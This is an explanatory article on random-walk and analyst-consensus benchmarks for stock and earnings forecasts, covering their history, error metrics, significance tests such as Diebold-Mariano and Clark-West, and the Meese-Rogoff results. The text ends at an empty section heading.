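# Random-walk and analyst-consensus benchmarks for stock-market forecasts: how hard they are to beat and when they fail

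## The two benchmarks and why forecasters use them

Banks, fund managers, newspapers, economists and computer models all publish forecasts of the stock market. Their skill is hard to judge from accuracy alone, because the market rises in most years and a forecaster who always predicts a rise will often be right. Researchers therefore compare each forecast with an alternative that takes almost no effort to produce. For share prices, the usual alternative is the no-change forecast, which sets the future price equal to the latest one. For company profits, it is the analyst consensus, which is the mean or median of analysts' current forecasts.

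A stock's price is what a buyer pays for one share at a given moment. Its return is the percentage gain from holding the share over some period, from both price changes and dividends (the cash a company pays its shareholders). Earnings per share, or EPS, is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. A valuation ratio is the price divided by a fundamental such as earnings or dividends, or the inverse. For example, a $100 share with an EPS of $5 has a price-earnings ratio of 20. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

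### The random walk

The no-change forecast comes from the random-walk model of prices. A series is a random walk if nobody can predict its next change from its past, apart from a possible constant average change. That constant is the drift. With P(t) for the price at time t, d for the drift and e for a random step that averages zero, the model is

P(t+1) = P(t) + d + e(t+1)

and without drift d is simply zero. The forecasts follow directly, as Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, sets out. Without drift, the forecast for k periods ahead is P(t), whatever k may be. With drift it is P(t) + k × d, a sloping line that starts afresh from the latest price each time a new one arrives.

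Share prices tend to move in proportion to their level, so analysts usually apply the model to the logarithm of the price, whose changes are close to percentage changes. Nau fits this version to month-end values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January 1950 to July 2009. The index rose by 0.57% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2%, and each month's change was not significantly correlated with changes in later months. From an index value of 1,000, the forecast for a year ahead is 1,000 without drift and about 1,071 with it. The drift is small compared with the usual variation in a single month, but it accumulates over longer horizons.

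Using either random-walk forecast doesn't imply a belief that the market will stand still or rise smoothly. The typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so a 4.2% error at one month becomes roughly 14.5% at twelve. The drift is also hard to estimate. The obvious estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps between them, and it changes a good deal with the starting date. For returns, the random walk with estimated drift becomes the historical-mean forecast, which predicts that the next return will equal the average of all past returns.

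### Where the idea came from

According to Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the French mathematician Louis Bachelier was the first to state and test the random walk, in 1900. He started from the principle that a speculator's expected profit should be zero. Economists ignored his work for about sixty years.

The practice of checking professional forecasters against a simple alternative began separately, with Alfred Cowles. He ran an investment service in Colorado Springs and, according to a Colorado College history, gave up forecasting after the crash of 1929 had embarrassed most forecasters. He then began collecting other people's forecasts. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1932) examined 45 agencies: 20 fire insurance companies and 16 financial services that picked individual stocks, and 25 publications that predicted the market as a whole, with some agencies evidently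 counted twice. According to ETF Trends, Cowles compared more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions over four and a half years with the Dow Jones average. In a 1944 follow-up, excerpted in the reading list *Bibliographie financière*, he wrote that the market forecasters' record from January 1928 to June 1932 showed no evidence of skill.

That verdict needs some qualification. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, cite later work showing that Cowles did not adjust returns for risk when he tested the Dow Theory, a well-known forecasting method. They also note that by 1944 he accepted that one forecaster's long run of success was more than luck. In addition, Cowles used the market average as his benchmark, which tests investment results, whereas a no-change forecast tests the accuracy of the predicted number.

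Statisticians returned to the question in the 1950s. In 1953, Maurice Kendall studied weekly changes in nineteen indices of British industrial shares, along with cotton and wheat prices, and found hardly any pattern. In a line that Fama quotes, Kendall wrote that the series behaved "almost as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price.

Eugene Fama's 1965 study applied the test to individual American stocks. Across the thirty companies of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, from about the end of 1957 to September 1962, the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged 0.026. Eleven of the thirty correlations were more than twice their standard error, so the random walk was not exactly right. But with well over a thousand daily observations per stock, a correlation of 0.06 is enough to reach that threshold, and it accounts for only about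 0.36% of the variation in the next day's change.

Fama and Marshall Blume tested whether traders could have profited from such slight predictability. They applied "filter" rules to the same stocks, buying after a price rose a set percentage from a low and selling after it fell by the same percentage from a high. With filters of 0.5% to 1.5%, the rules beat simply holding the stock, but the advantage vanished once Fama and Blume subtracted the clearing fee of about 0.1% per round trip that even exchange members had to pay. This is probably the best practical reason for the no-change benchmark. Past prices hold a little information about short-run changes, but a model has to find a very faint pattern to do better than the latest price.

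### Why competition should remove predictable changes

Kendall and others found evidence for the random walk years before anyone could explain it rigorously. Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, did so in 1965. In *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Delcey traces Samuelson's argument in its original setting, commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity on a later date at a price fixed now.

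On the delivery date the futures price must equal the commodity's cash price, or traders could profit from the difference. Before then, nobody knows what the cash price will be. Samuelson assumed that traders know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and that competition pushes the futures price to their probability-weighted average. Suppose wheat will sell for 100 after a good harvest and 140 after a poor one, and the two are equally likely. The futures price today is 120. Tomorrow a weather report will change the chance of a poor harvest to either 75% or 25%, with equal likelihood, and the futures price will go to 130 or 110. The average of those two prices is still 120. If traders had good reason to expect 130 tomorrow, they would buy today and push the price up to 130 immediately.

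The expected price change is therefore zero, even though wheat harvests may follow patterns. Traders have already priced in those patterns, so only news can move the price.

An expected price change of zero would be too strict an assumption for shares. The abstract of Samuelson's 1965 paper, *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted as Samuelson, 2015), moves from zero expected gain to a constant average percentage gain. *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly* (Samuelson, 1973) extends the result to stocks, assuming that a stock's price equals the expected value of its future dividends, discounted at a rate suited to its risk. The drift comes from the discounting. If investors require 8% a year to hold a risky share, and expect it to be worth $105 in a year after paying a $3 dividend, they will pay $100 for it now. Everyone can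 foresee the $5 rise, but competition doesn't remove it, because it is part of the return investors require for bearing the risk. Competition removes only the predictable gains beyond that return.

The argument depends on its assumptions, and Delcey quotes Samuelson's warning that it "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well." Traders may have the probabilities wrong, and some may know more than others; the 1973 paper allows for a group of better-informed investors who earn above-average gains. Peterson and Leuthold (1982), in *Using Mechanical Trading Systems to Evaluate the Weak Form Efficiency*, tested twenty filter rules on hog futures from 1973 to 1977. All twenty made average profits, before commissions, that were too large to attribute to chance. The rules traded the same price history, so they are far from twenty independent tests, but the result goes against the theory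 in the kind of market for which Samuelson devised it.

### Martingales and efficient markets

What Samuelson derived was, strictly, a martingale: a series whose expected next value, given what people know now, equals its current value.

E[P(t+1) | information at t] = P(t)

Only the average change is restricted, so the size of the swings may be quite predictable, with turbulent months following turbulent months. In the textbook random walk, by contrast, the steps are independent of one another and their distribution never changes. Samuelson insisted on the difference, telling his former student Robert Merton in an interview, "I have never believed in the true random walk" (Merton, 2018, *Samuelson Interview*). Under a true random walk, he said, a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

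Economists also use "random walk" more loosely. Lo (1997), in *A Nonrandom Walk Down Wall Street*, distinguishes versions in which the steps are independent and identically distributed, only independent, or only uncorrelated. If the steps are only uncorrelated, linear methods such as ordinary regression on past returns will fail, but a nonlinear method might still find a pattern. This matters for machine learning, whose main attraction is that it can detect nonlinear patterns.

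The no-change forecast does not need the strict version. If prices are a martingale, today's price is already the forecast with the smallest average squared error, as Lo points out. (It does not follow that a rise and a fall are equally likely. A price that gains $1 nine times in ten and loses $9 the tenth time has an expected change of zero.)

Market efficiency is a separate idea. Fama calls a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information, but concedes that nobody can test this definition by itself. A test also needs an assumption about the return investors require, which can change. If a recession looks likely, investors may demand a higher return for holding shares. Prices then fall, which raises the expected return. A model that captures this pattern can beat both the no-change and the historical-mean forecast even if nobody in the market has made a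 mistake.

The random walk can therefore fail in an efficient market, and to some extent it has failed in practice. Under a random walk, the variance of two-week returns should be twice that of one-week returns. For an index that gives equal weight to every American stock on two exchanges, Lo reports a two-week variance 27% above that level between 1962 and 1992, far more than chance would explain. For an index weighted by company size, the excess was 6%, which chance could explain, so the pattern seems to lie mainly in the shares of smaller companies. Lo and MacKinlay, who devised this test, caution in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow A Random Walk* (1988) that rejecting the random walk reveals little about efficiency without an explicit economic model of how prices form. Likewise, beating the no-change forecast shows that returns were predictable but doesn't settle whether the market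 was inefficient.

### The analyst consensus

Earnings need a different benchmark because nobody trades them. If it becomes clear that a company will earn more next year, its share price can rise immediately, but its reported earnings can't change until it publishes its next accounts. Samuelson's argument that price changes are unpredictable therefore doesn't extend to earnings, and last year's figure is only a crude starting point for forecasting them.

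Analysts at banks and brokerage firms publish EPS forecasts for the companies they follow, and data firms collect them. If five analysts expect $4.80, $4.90, $5.00, $5.10 and $5.70, the consensus is $5.10 by the mean and $5.00 by the median. The high forecast of $5.70 pulls up the mean but not the median. Anyone can look up the current consensus for a large company at little or no cost. It also includes information that past accounts lack, because analysts read the company's guidance and know about a lost contract, a new factory or a rise in fuel prices well before it appears in the accounts. Averaging cancels some of the analysts' individual errors, but not the ones they share.

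So the consensus is, in principle, harder to beat than last year's earnings. It is also a more useful benchmark, because an investor who can get it for free gains only from a model that improves on it. But the case for using it as a benchmark rests on its track record, and no theorem comparable to Samuelson's supports it.

Beating the analyst consensus on EPS does not guarantee a better price forecast. Fama (1995), in *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices*, a reprint of a 1965 article, argues more generally that company analysis is useless in an efficient market unless the analyst has information or insights that the price does not yet reflect. A model may predict EPS more accurately than the consensus by using facts that investors have already traded on, so the price may already reflect them.

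### How the benchmarks connect

Price, earnings and the price-earnings ratio are tied together by arithmetic. The price is the ratio multiplied by EPS, so in logarithms the changes add up:

change in log price = change in log price-earnings ratio + change in log earnings

This identity holds for any company with positive earnings, provided both terms use the same measure of earnings, so forecasts of any two of the quantities determine the third.

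The $100 share has an EPS of $5 and a ratio of 20. If the consensus is for EPS to grow 10%, to $5.50, a no-change forecast of the price implies that the ratio will fall 9%, to about 18.2 (100 ÷ 5.50), while a no-change forecast of the ratio implies that the price will rise 10%, to $110. In logarithms, the earnings growth of 0.095 equals the rise in the price plus the fall in the ratio, so it can also be split between them. With a price drift of 7%, for example, the price rises to $107 and the ratio falls to about 19.5.

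The two no-change forecasts therefore agree only when expected earnings growth is zero, and forecasters expect most companies' earnings to grow most of the time. A model can beat a no-change forecast of the ratio by holding the price constant and letting earnings rise, without any information about where the price will go.

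## How a model is scored against a benchmark

A model can beat a benchmark on one measure of error and lose to it on another. If A(t) is the actual value in period t and F(t) the forecast of it, the error is e(t) = A(t) − F(t). The two usual ways to average the errors over n forecasts are

root mean squared error (RMSE) = √[(1/n) × Σ e(t)²]

mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) × Σ |e(t)|

Mean absolute error and root mean squared error are both in the units of the forecast, such as dollars or index points. Root mean squared error gives large errors more weight because it squares each error, so one error of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred errors of 1.

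The choice between squared and absolute error can change which forecast scores better. In the earlier example, a price gains $1 nine times in ten and loses $9 the tenth time. The no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 9, and a constant forecast of +$1 has one of 10. On mean absolute error the order reverses, with 1.80 for no change and 1.00 for +$1. This happens because the mean of the possible outcomes, here $0, minimises squared error, while the median, here +$1, minimises absolute error. The martingale argument for the no-change forecast concerns the mean, so it supports that forecast only on squared error.

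### Measures relative to a benchmark

An RMSE of 50 index points means little until the reader knows what the benchmark scored on the same days. Three measures build the comparison in:

Theil's U = RMSE of the model ÷ RMSE of the no-change forecast

mean absolute scaled error (MASE) = MAE of the model ÷ MAE of the no-change forecast in the training data

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ (model's error)² ÷ Σ (benchmark's error)²

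The model beats the benchmark if U is below one or the out-of-sample R² is above zero. Against a no-change benchmark the two measures are equivalent, since R² = 1 − U². (Theil defined more than one U; this version compares a model with no change.) MASE divides the model's error by the benchmark's error in the training period, so if the market has since become more volatile, even the no-change forecast will score above one. For seasonal data, forecasters often replace the no-change forecast with a repeat of the last full season. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for industrial data such as sensor readings, rescales its version of MASE so that this seasonal forecast scores one. Repeating the latest value scores 1.217 there, so it would be too easy a benchmark. Share prices have no comparable season, so the latest value is the natural choice.

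The standard formula for scoring return forecasts comes from Campbell and Thompson (2008), *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*. Their benchmark is the historical-mean forecast, calculated from all returns back to 1871, even when the data for a rival predictor start decades later. This gives the benchmark an advantage, but a real investor would also have had the earlier returns.

An out-of-sample R² can be interpreted only if its benchmark is named. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports results against the last price, the historical mean and zero. The choice of benchmark can change R² by more than a model adds. In Nau's S&P 500 data, a constant forecast equal to the monthly drift of 0.57% would have had an R² of about 1.8% against a no-change forecast (0.57² ÷ (0.57² + 4.2²), where 4.2% is the standard deviation). A model tested against a no-change forecast in a rising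 market can therefore look skilful just by predicting the average rise.

### Why copying yesterday's price looks accurate

The R² that most statistical software prints instead compares the model with the average of all the actual values in the test. That average is a very weak benchmark for prices. The table below illustrates this with six days of prices for an imaginary share, three when it traded near $100 and three from years later, when it traded near $200. One model copies the previous close. A second, "wrong-way" model always predicts a $1 move in the opposite direction to the actual move.

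| Day | Previous close | Actual close | Error of copying | Wrong-way forecast | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
| 2 | 102 | 101 | −1 | 103 | −2 |
| 3 | 101 | 103 | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 198 | −2 | 201 | −3 |
| 5 | 198 | 201 | 3 | 197 | 4 |
| 6 | 201 | 199 | −2 | 202 | −3 |

The squared errors of the no-change forecast, which copies the previous close, add up to 26. The squared distances of the six closes from their own average, about $151, add up to 14,217. The no-change forecast therefore has an ordinary R² of 1 − 26/14,217 = 0.998, although it never predicts a move. The wrong-way model gets the direction wrong every day, but its squared errors add up to 56, which still gives an R² of 0.996. Measured against the no-change forecast, its Theil's U is 1.47 and its out-of-sample R² is −1.15.

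Nobody would have forecast the average price of $151 on any of those days. Over a long test, prices move far from their average, so any forecast that starts from the latest price will beat the average easily. Nau points out that a regression with a large R² may still do worse than a random walk.

A model's forecasts can correlate almost perfectly with actual prices and still be no better than copying the last price. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the next day's close of the S&P 500 using data from 2006 to 2025 and tested on the last fifth. Copying today's close gave a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closes (an R² of 0.995) and an RMSE of 53.16 index points. Their best linear model had an RMSE of 54.63. They also trained several designs of LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and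 carries a memory forward. They trained each design thirty times, and the best had an average RMSE of 54.06. All of these models had correlations of about 0.997, but none beat copying.

Sitaula and Opitz also describe two ways a researcher can report a much lower RMSE without forecasting any better. Smoothing the test prices before scoring lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points, because the model no longer has to predict the noise. Reporting the best of many training runs instead of their average lowers it by another 1 to 3 points. They estimate that the two together can turn an RMSE of 55 into a reported 34, and readers can't detect this if the paper leaves out the no-change forecast.

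Sometimes a model learns to copy the current price. In *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions* (2025), a price model came within 2% of the next close on 75.52% of test days, but the researchers found that each forecast was just the current day's price. Deliberately using the current day's price as the forecast came within 2% on 76.56% of days. The simplest safeguard is to score forecasts of the change or the return, because copying then means predicting zero every time, which is easy to spot.

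### Testing whether a difference is luck

Suppose a model does have a lower error than its benchmark. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's:

d(t) = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

The test statistic is the average of d(t) divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is usually taken as evidence that the model is better than the benchmark, and a value below about −2 as evidence that it is worse. Absolute errors, or any other measure of loss, can replace squared errors. The standard error has to account for any overlap between forecasts. Two forecasts of the coming year's return made a month apart share eleven months of the outcome, so a hundred monthly forecasts of this kind provide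 far less evidence than a hundred forecasts for separate years.

The plain test misleads when the benchmark is a special case of the model, which statisticians call nesting. A regression that predicts the price change from a constant and the dividend yield becomes the no-change forecast if both coefficients are zero. Most return models nest their benchmark in this way. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, show why this matters. Write y for the actual change and f for the larger model's forecast of it. The no-change forecast has an error of y and the larger model an error of y − f, so

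y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f²

If changes are unpredictable, f is only noise from estimating coefficients whose true value is zero. It is unrelated to y, so the product yf averages out to zero. But f² is never negative, so the larger model should lose by the average of f², even though the two forecasts would be identical with the true coefficients.

The loss depends on how much data was used to estimate the model. Estimating one needless constant raises the mean squared error by about 1% with 100 observations and by about 10% with 10. Clark and West also simulated an unpredictable series and forecast it using a model with a constant and one useless predictor, estimated from 120 observations. Over 144 forecasts, the no-change model had the lower error in 90.3% of the simulations. A Diebold-Mariano test that should wrongly favour the larger model 10% of the time generally did so less than 2% of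 the time. The test is therefore too strict and will miss some real predictability.

The Clark-West correction adds the expected loss back. For a general benchmark with forecast b, the researcher calculates

c(t) = (benchmark's error)² − [(model's error)² − (b − f)²]

for each period, then divides the average by its standard error as before. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, recommend rejecting the benchmark if the result exceeds 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level. They apply it to stock returns, with the dividend-price ratio as the predictor and a constant expected return as the benchmark. The benchmark's mean squared error was 18.91 and the larger model's was 19.14, so on the raw numbers the ratio was worse than useless. The adjustment was about 0.67, which brings the larger model down to roughly 18.47 and puts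 it ahead. But the statistic was only 1.17, which is weak evidence at best. When they estimated the model from a moving window of recent data instead of the whole past, the statistic was 0.04.

The corrected test can also reject the benchmark too often. In the 2006 paper's simulations of forecasts twelve periods ahead, with 120 observations for estimation and 120 forecasts, a test designed to wrongly reject the benchmark 10% of the time did so 18.8% of the time.

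A significant Clark-West result means that the predictor contains some information, but not that using the model would have improved anyone's forecasts, because a real forecaster has to work with noisy coefficient estimates. Campbell and Thompson leave out the correction because they want to know which forecasts were better. A study can correctly report both a significant Clark-West statistic and a negative out-of-sample R² for the same model, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

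### How much data a small gain needs

Even a genuine predictor of returns is very hard to confirm. In a regression with one predictor and T observations, the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is tied to the R² by

t² = (T − 2) × R² ÷ (1 − R²) ≈ T × R²

when R² is small. With a monthly R² of 0.5%, reaching t = 2 takes T = 4 ÷ 0.005 = 800 months, or 67 years. Ten years of monthly data would give a typical t of about 0.8, which nobody would take seriously.

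Eight hundred months is also optimistic, because about half of all samples that long would fall below t = 2 by chance. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the forecaster needs about 1,600 months. Daily data help only if the daily pattern is strong enough. Fama found an average correlation of 0.026 between one day's price change and the next, which is an R² of 0.07%. At that strength, a forecaster would need about 5,900 trading days of data on a single stock, more than 23 years, to reach t = 2.

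Estimating the slope also adds about 1/N to the mean squared error when the training data have N months, by the arithmetic in the last section. If the true R² is 0.5% and the model has 200 months of training data, this added error roughly cancels the gain from the predictor, so the model should only tie with the historical mean. *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of Campbell and Thompson's paper, finds that a variable that does predict returns is still quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. A few decades of results, good or bad, are poor evidence of whether a variable predicts returns.

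### What a small R² is worth

Campbell and Thompson show that an R² of 0.5% is large enough to be useful. They consider an investor who divides money between shares and safe bills, likes a high average return and dislikes variance. Let γ measure how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and let S be the market's Sharpe ratio, the average equity premium divided by the premium's standard deviation.

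Without a forecast, the investor keeps a fixed share of the money in stocks and earns an average of S²/γ above the bill rate. With a forecast, the investor holds more stock when the predicted premium is high and less when it is low, and earns (S² + R²) ÷ [γ × (1 − R²)]. The difference is

extra return = (1/γ) × [R² ÷ (1 − R²)] × (1 + S²)

As a proportion of the original premium, this is close to R²/S² when both are small. An R² should therefore be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, S², which is only about 1% for monthly returns.

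In their data since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.108, so S² is 0.0117. Take an investor with γ = 3. Without a forecast, the average gain over bills is 0.0117 ÷ 3 = 0.39% a month, or about 4.7% a year. A predictor with an R² of 0.5% adds (1/3) × (0.005 ÷ 0.995) × 1.0117 = 0.17% a month, or about 2% a year. That is an improvement of 44%. (Campbell and Thompson's own case, with an R² of 0.43%, gives 36% by the shorter formula.)

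The figure somewhat overstates the forecast's value, because in this model half of the extra return only compensates the investor for taking more risk. The formula also assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients, can borrow freely and trades at no cost. Still, even a gain of 1% a year would interest most fund managers, and a predictor that takes 67 years to confirm would provide it.

The formula also helps identify implausibly high R² values. A monthly R² of 5% would multiply the same investor's average premium by more than five. Campbell and Thompson argue that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe". The first thing to check for in such a result is look-ahead bias.

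### Does squared error favour the random walk?

Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Why is it so difficult to outperform the random walk?*, object to the whole method of scoring models against a random walk by the size of their errors. Meese and Rogoff found in 1983 that exchange-rate models could not beat a random walk out of sample, a result known as the Meese-Rogoff puzzle. Some economists think the same is true of share prices. Moosa and Vaz argue that this is no puzzle, because root mean square error (RMSE) and similar measures reflect only the size of the error. Using one model for shares that pay dividends and another for shares that don't, they show that as prices become more volatile, the random walk's RMSE rises, but the models' RMSE rises faster.

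Some algebra helps to judge this. Let m be the part of the price change that the best possible forecast would capture; the rest is noise. For a model that forecasts f,

model's mean squared error − no-change mean squared error = average of (f − m)² − average of m²

The noise cancels out because it affects both forecasts equally. Volatility alone therefore doesn't favour either forecast, and a model that gets m right will always win on average. But volatility also makes coefficients harder to estimate, which pushes f further from m. This would produce the pattern that Moosa and Vaz report, but only because the model's forecasts had become worse, which RMSE should penalise.

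Their argument against relying on RMSE alone is stronger when a model exaggerates. Suppose the predictable part of the change is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the model always gets the sign of the predictable part right but forecasts +3 or −3. Its mean squared error is 104, against 101 for a no-change forecast, so anyone comparing only RMSEs would reject it. Yet its forecasts clearly contain useful information, because dividing them by three would reduce the mean squared error to 100.

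Moosa and Burns (2015), in *The Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, propose judging exchange-rate models by direction and profit, and find that models can outperform the random walk on those measures. They also object to models that use the latest value as an input, arguing that this uses one random walk to beat another. That objection seems mistaken for prices, because any sensible price forecast will be mostly the latest price plus a small correction, and the test is whether the correction helps.

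#### Direction

A no-change forecast doesn't predict a direction, so it can't be the benchmark when a model is scored on direction. Researchers have to use another simple rule, such as "always up", and can easily choose one that is too weak.

*A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Chen, 2026) tests several models on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each model is given the day's opening price and predicts whether the close will be above the previous day's close. Over the last 800 trading days to March 2024, predicting "up" every day was right 52.57% of the time, and the best model, a logistic regression, was right 71.09% of the time. But the overnight move, which is already known at the open, counts towards the result. If overnight moves account for a third of the variance of daily changes and are unrelated to the moves that follow, then predicting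 that the close will be on the same side of the previous close as the open is right about 70% of the time (assuming normally distributed changes). Chen doesn't test this rule, which is the true no-change forecast at the open. A trader who buys at the open also can't earn the overnight move. The 71% is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

Scoring only direction also ignores the size of each move, which discards a lot of evidence. For normally distributed returns that average zero, an R² of 0.5% corresponds to a hit rate of only 52.3%. Distinguishing that from a coin toss at t = 2 takes about 1,970 months of data, compared with 800 for the regression. In Chen's results, for example, two of the models differed clearly in squared error on the Diebold-Mariano test (p < 0.001), but a test of how often each got the direction right gave p = 0.076.

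A high hit rate may not produce a profit. If a price rises $1 in 90% of periods and falls $9 in the other 10%, a forecast that always predicts a rise has a hit rate of 90%, but trading on it makes an average profit of zero.

#### Profit

Profit does take the size of moves into account, and it is closely related to the Clark-West test. Against a no-change benchmark, the corrected difference c(t) is 2yf. An investor who takes a position proportional to the forecast f each period earns yf. The Clark-West statistic therefore tests whether this investor makes money on average, before costs. The exaggerating model passes because its forecasts have the right sign on average, and the size of the position only scales the profit. Moosa and Vaz can thus get much of what they want without giving up squared error.

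Profit is also an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. It depends on trading costs, which erased the advantage of the filter rules that Fama and Blume tested, and a few days of large price moves can account for most of it. Profit can also come from taking risk. A rule that owns shares most of the time will earn most of the equity premium whether or not it can forecast, so it should be compared with holding the market at the same level of risk.

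Which of the three measures is fairest depends on how the forecast is used. Squared error is the right measure for someone who needs the predicted value itself, for instance to value a company. For trading, profit after costs, compared with the return from holding the market, is more relevant. Hit rate is the least informative of the three and hard to interpret without the sizes of the moves.

### When a losing forecast is still useful

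The exaggerating model loses to the benchmark but could still improve it. Forecast encompassing is the general form of this idea. Take a weighted average of the two forecasts:

combined forecast = (1 − λ) × benchmark + λ × model

If the model's best weight λ in a combined forecast is zero, the benchmark encompasses the model, meaning the model adds nothing to it. If λ is above zero, the combined forecast is more accurate than the benchmark alone, even when the model is less accurate than the benchmark. Clark and West show that their corrected statistic is algebraically the same as an encompassing test.

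A forecast that is less accurate than the benchmark can still improve it when the two are combined, provided their errors are not too closely correlated. Suppose the analyst consensus for a company's EPS has a mean squared error of 1.00 and a statistical model has one of 1.50, with no bias in either. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model is 0.30, and the combination has a mean squared error of 0.88, which is 12% lower than that of the consensus alone. The benefit disappears at a correlation of about 0.82, because the model then makes largely the same errors as the analysts.

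In *Model-Based Earnings Forecasts vs. Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, Harris and Wang built an earnings model from accounting figures and share prices, using American data from 1976 to 2015, and found it generally more accurate than the analyst consensus. But their encompassing tests showed that analysts' forecasts still helped to explain future earnings after they controlled for the model's forecasts, which they attribute to analysts' private information. So an investor who finds a model that beats the consensus shouldn't necessarily discard the consensus.

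The best weight has to be estimated, which adds noise, as with any coefficient. A plain average of the two forecasts avoids that noise. In the EPS example, its mean squared error is 0.93, slightly worse than the ideal combination but still better than the consensus.

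## Statistical models of the whole market's price and return

The no-change forecast became famous through a test on exchange rates. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether three leading economic models of the time could forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket of currencies. The models explained a currency's value by money supplies, national incomes, interest rates and, in some versions, expected inflation and trade balances, and they fitted past data reasonably well.

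Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies started to float, to June 1981. They estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added a month of data, estimated the model again and made new forecasts, repeating this until the data ended. They also gave the models a large advantage by using the actual future values of money supplies and interest rates, which someone forecasting an exchange rate a year ahead would normally have to forecast too.

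The models still lost. The table below gives root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent, for versions of the three models that use price levels instead of money supplies. The main versions did about as badly. The "best model" is whichever of the three had the lowest error in each case, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Exchange rate | No change, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | No change, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
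|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

A few variants beat the no-change forecast in some cases. One model had an error of 16.0% for the yen against the mark at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for no change. But Meese and Rogoff found no variant that won consistently across currencies. The no-change forecast was hard to improve on even though it was inaccurate, with an error of 18% on the yen.

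### The same test on stock markets

Flood and Rose (2008), in *Why so Glum?*, applied this method to stock indices, keeping as close as they could to the original dates and design. According to Mangee (2011), in *The puzzle of long swings in equity markets*, they tested three versions of the Gordon growth model, using dividends, earnings, or both together with short-term interest rates. In its simplest form the model is

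price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

Flood and Rose gave the models the dividends and earnings that companies later reported, but none beat a random walk at horizons of one to twelve months.

The formula suggests why knowing future dividends helps so little. With a dividend of $4, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the price is $100. If investors expect 5% growth instead, the price rises to $133, although next year's dividend is still $4. Most of the price depends on the dividends investors expect in later years and the return they require, neither of which appears in company accounts.

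Mangee's replication of the earnings model produced figures close to Flood and Rose's own. From September 1973 to September 1981, the model had an error of 12.7% at one month and 38.4% at twelve, while the no-change forecast had errors of 3.4% and 12.3%. The earnings model's error at one month was about as large as the no-change forecast's at twelve, probably because the model calculated the price from earnings without starting from the latest price.

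In *Can Structural Change Explain the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle?*, Mangee (2016) argues that the relation between prices and fundamentals keeps changing, so a model with fixed coefficients must fail. He divided the years 1959 to 2009 into fifteen periods at the points where statistical tests showed a change. Within each period he fitted a model that started from the previous price and added earnings, industrial production, interest rates, inflation, oil prices and a long-run average of the market. Its errors averaged 35% below those of the no-change forecast, and at twelve months it got the direction right 94% of the time. Mangee concludes that this overturns Flood and Rose's result.

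Mangee has good evidence that prices and fundamentals move together, but this probably doesn't show that the model can forecast prices. The model was given future fundamentals, which no real forecaster has, so its success is much less convincing than a failure would have been. Forecasters also couldn't have known at the time where one of the fifteen periods would end. In the 1973–81 period, the model's error fell from 14.3% at six months to 5.1% at twenty-four, which is strange because real forecasts normally get less accurate at longer horizons.

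### Why the historical mean replaced no change

Adding drift to the random walk did little to improve currency forecasts. In Meese and Rogoff's data, it slightly improved the six- and twelve-month forecasts of the pound but made forecasts of the yen and the trade-weighted dollar much worse. Drift is more useful for stocks. From 1872 to 2005, the American equity premium averaged 4.85% a year with a standard deviation of 17.79%, so predicting that average every year would have had an R² of about 7% against a forecast of zero.

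A return model therefore needs a benchmark that already includes the average premium. Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, point out that an influential study by Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that investors could have profited from predictability without making this comparison. Goyal and Welch used the historical mean as their benchmark, calculated only from returns up to the forecast date. This benchmark is rather imprecise, since the standard error of the average premium is still about four percentage points after twenty years of data. Yet 46 of 51 regressions that forecast annual returns had a larger root mean squared error than the historical mean.

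### What happened to the standard predictors

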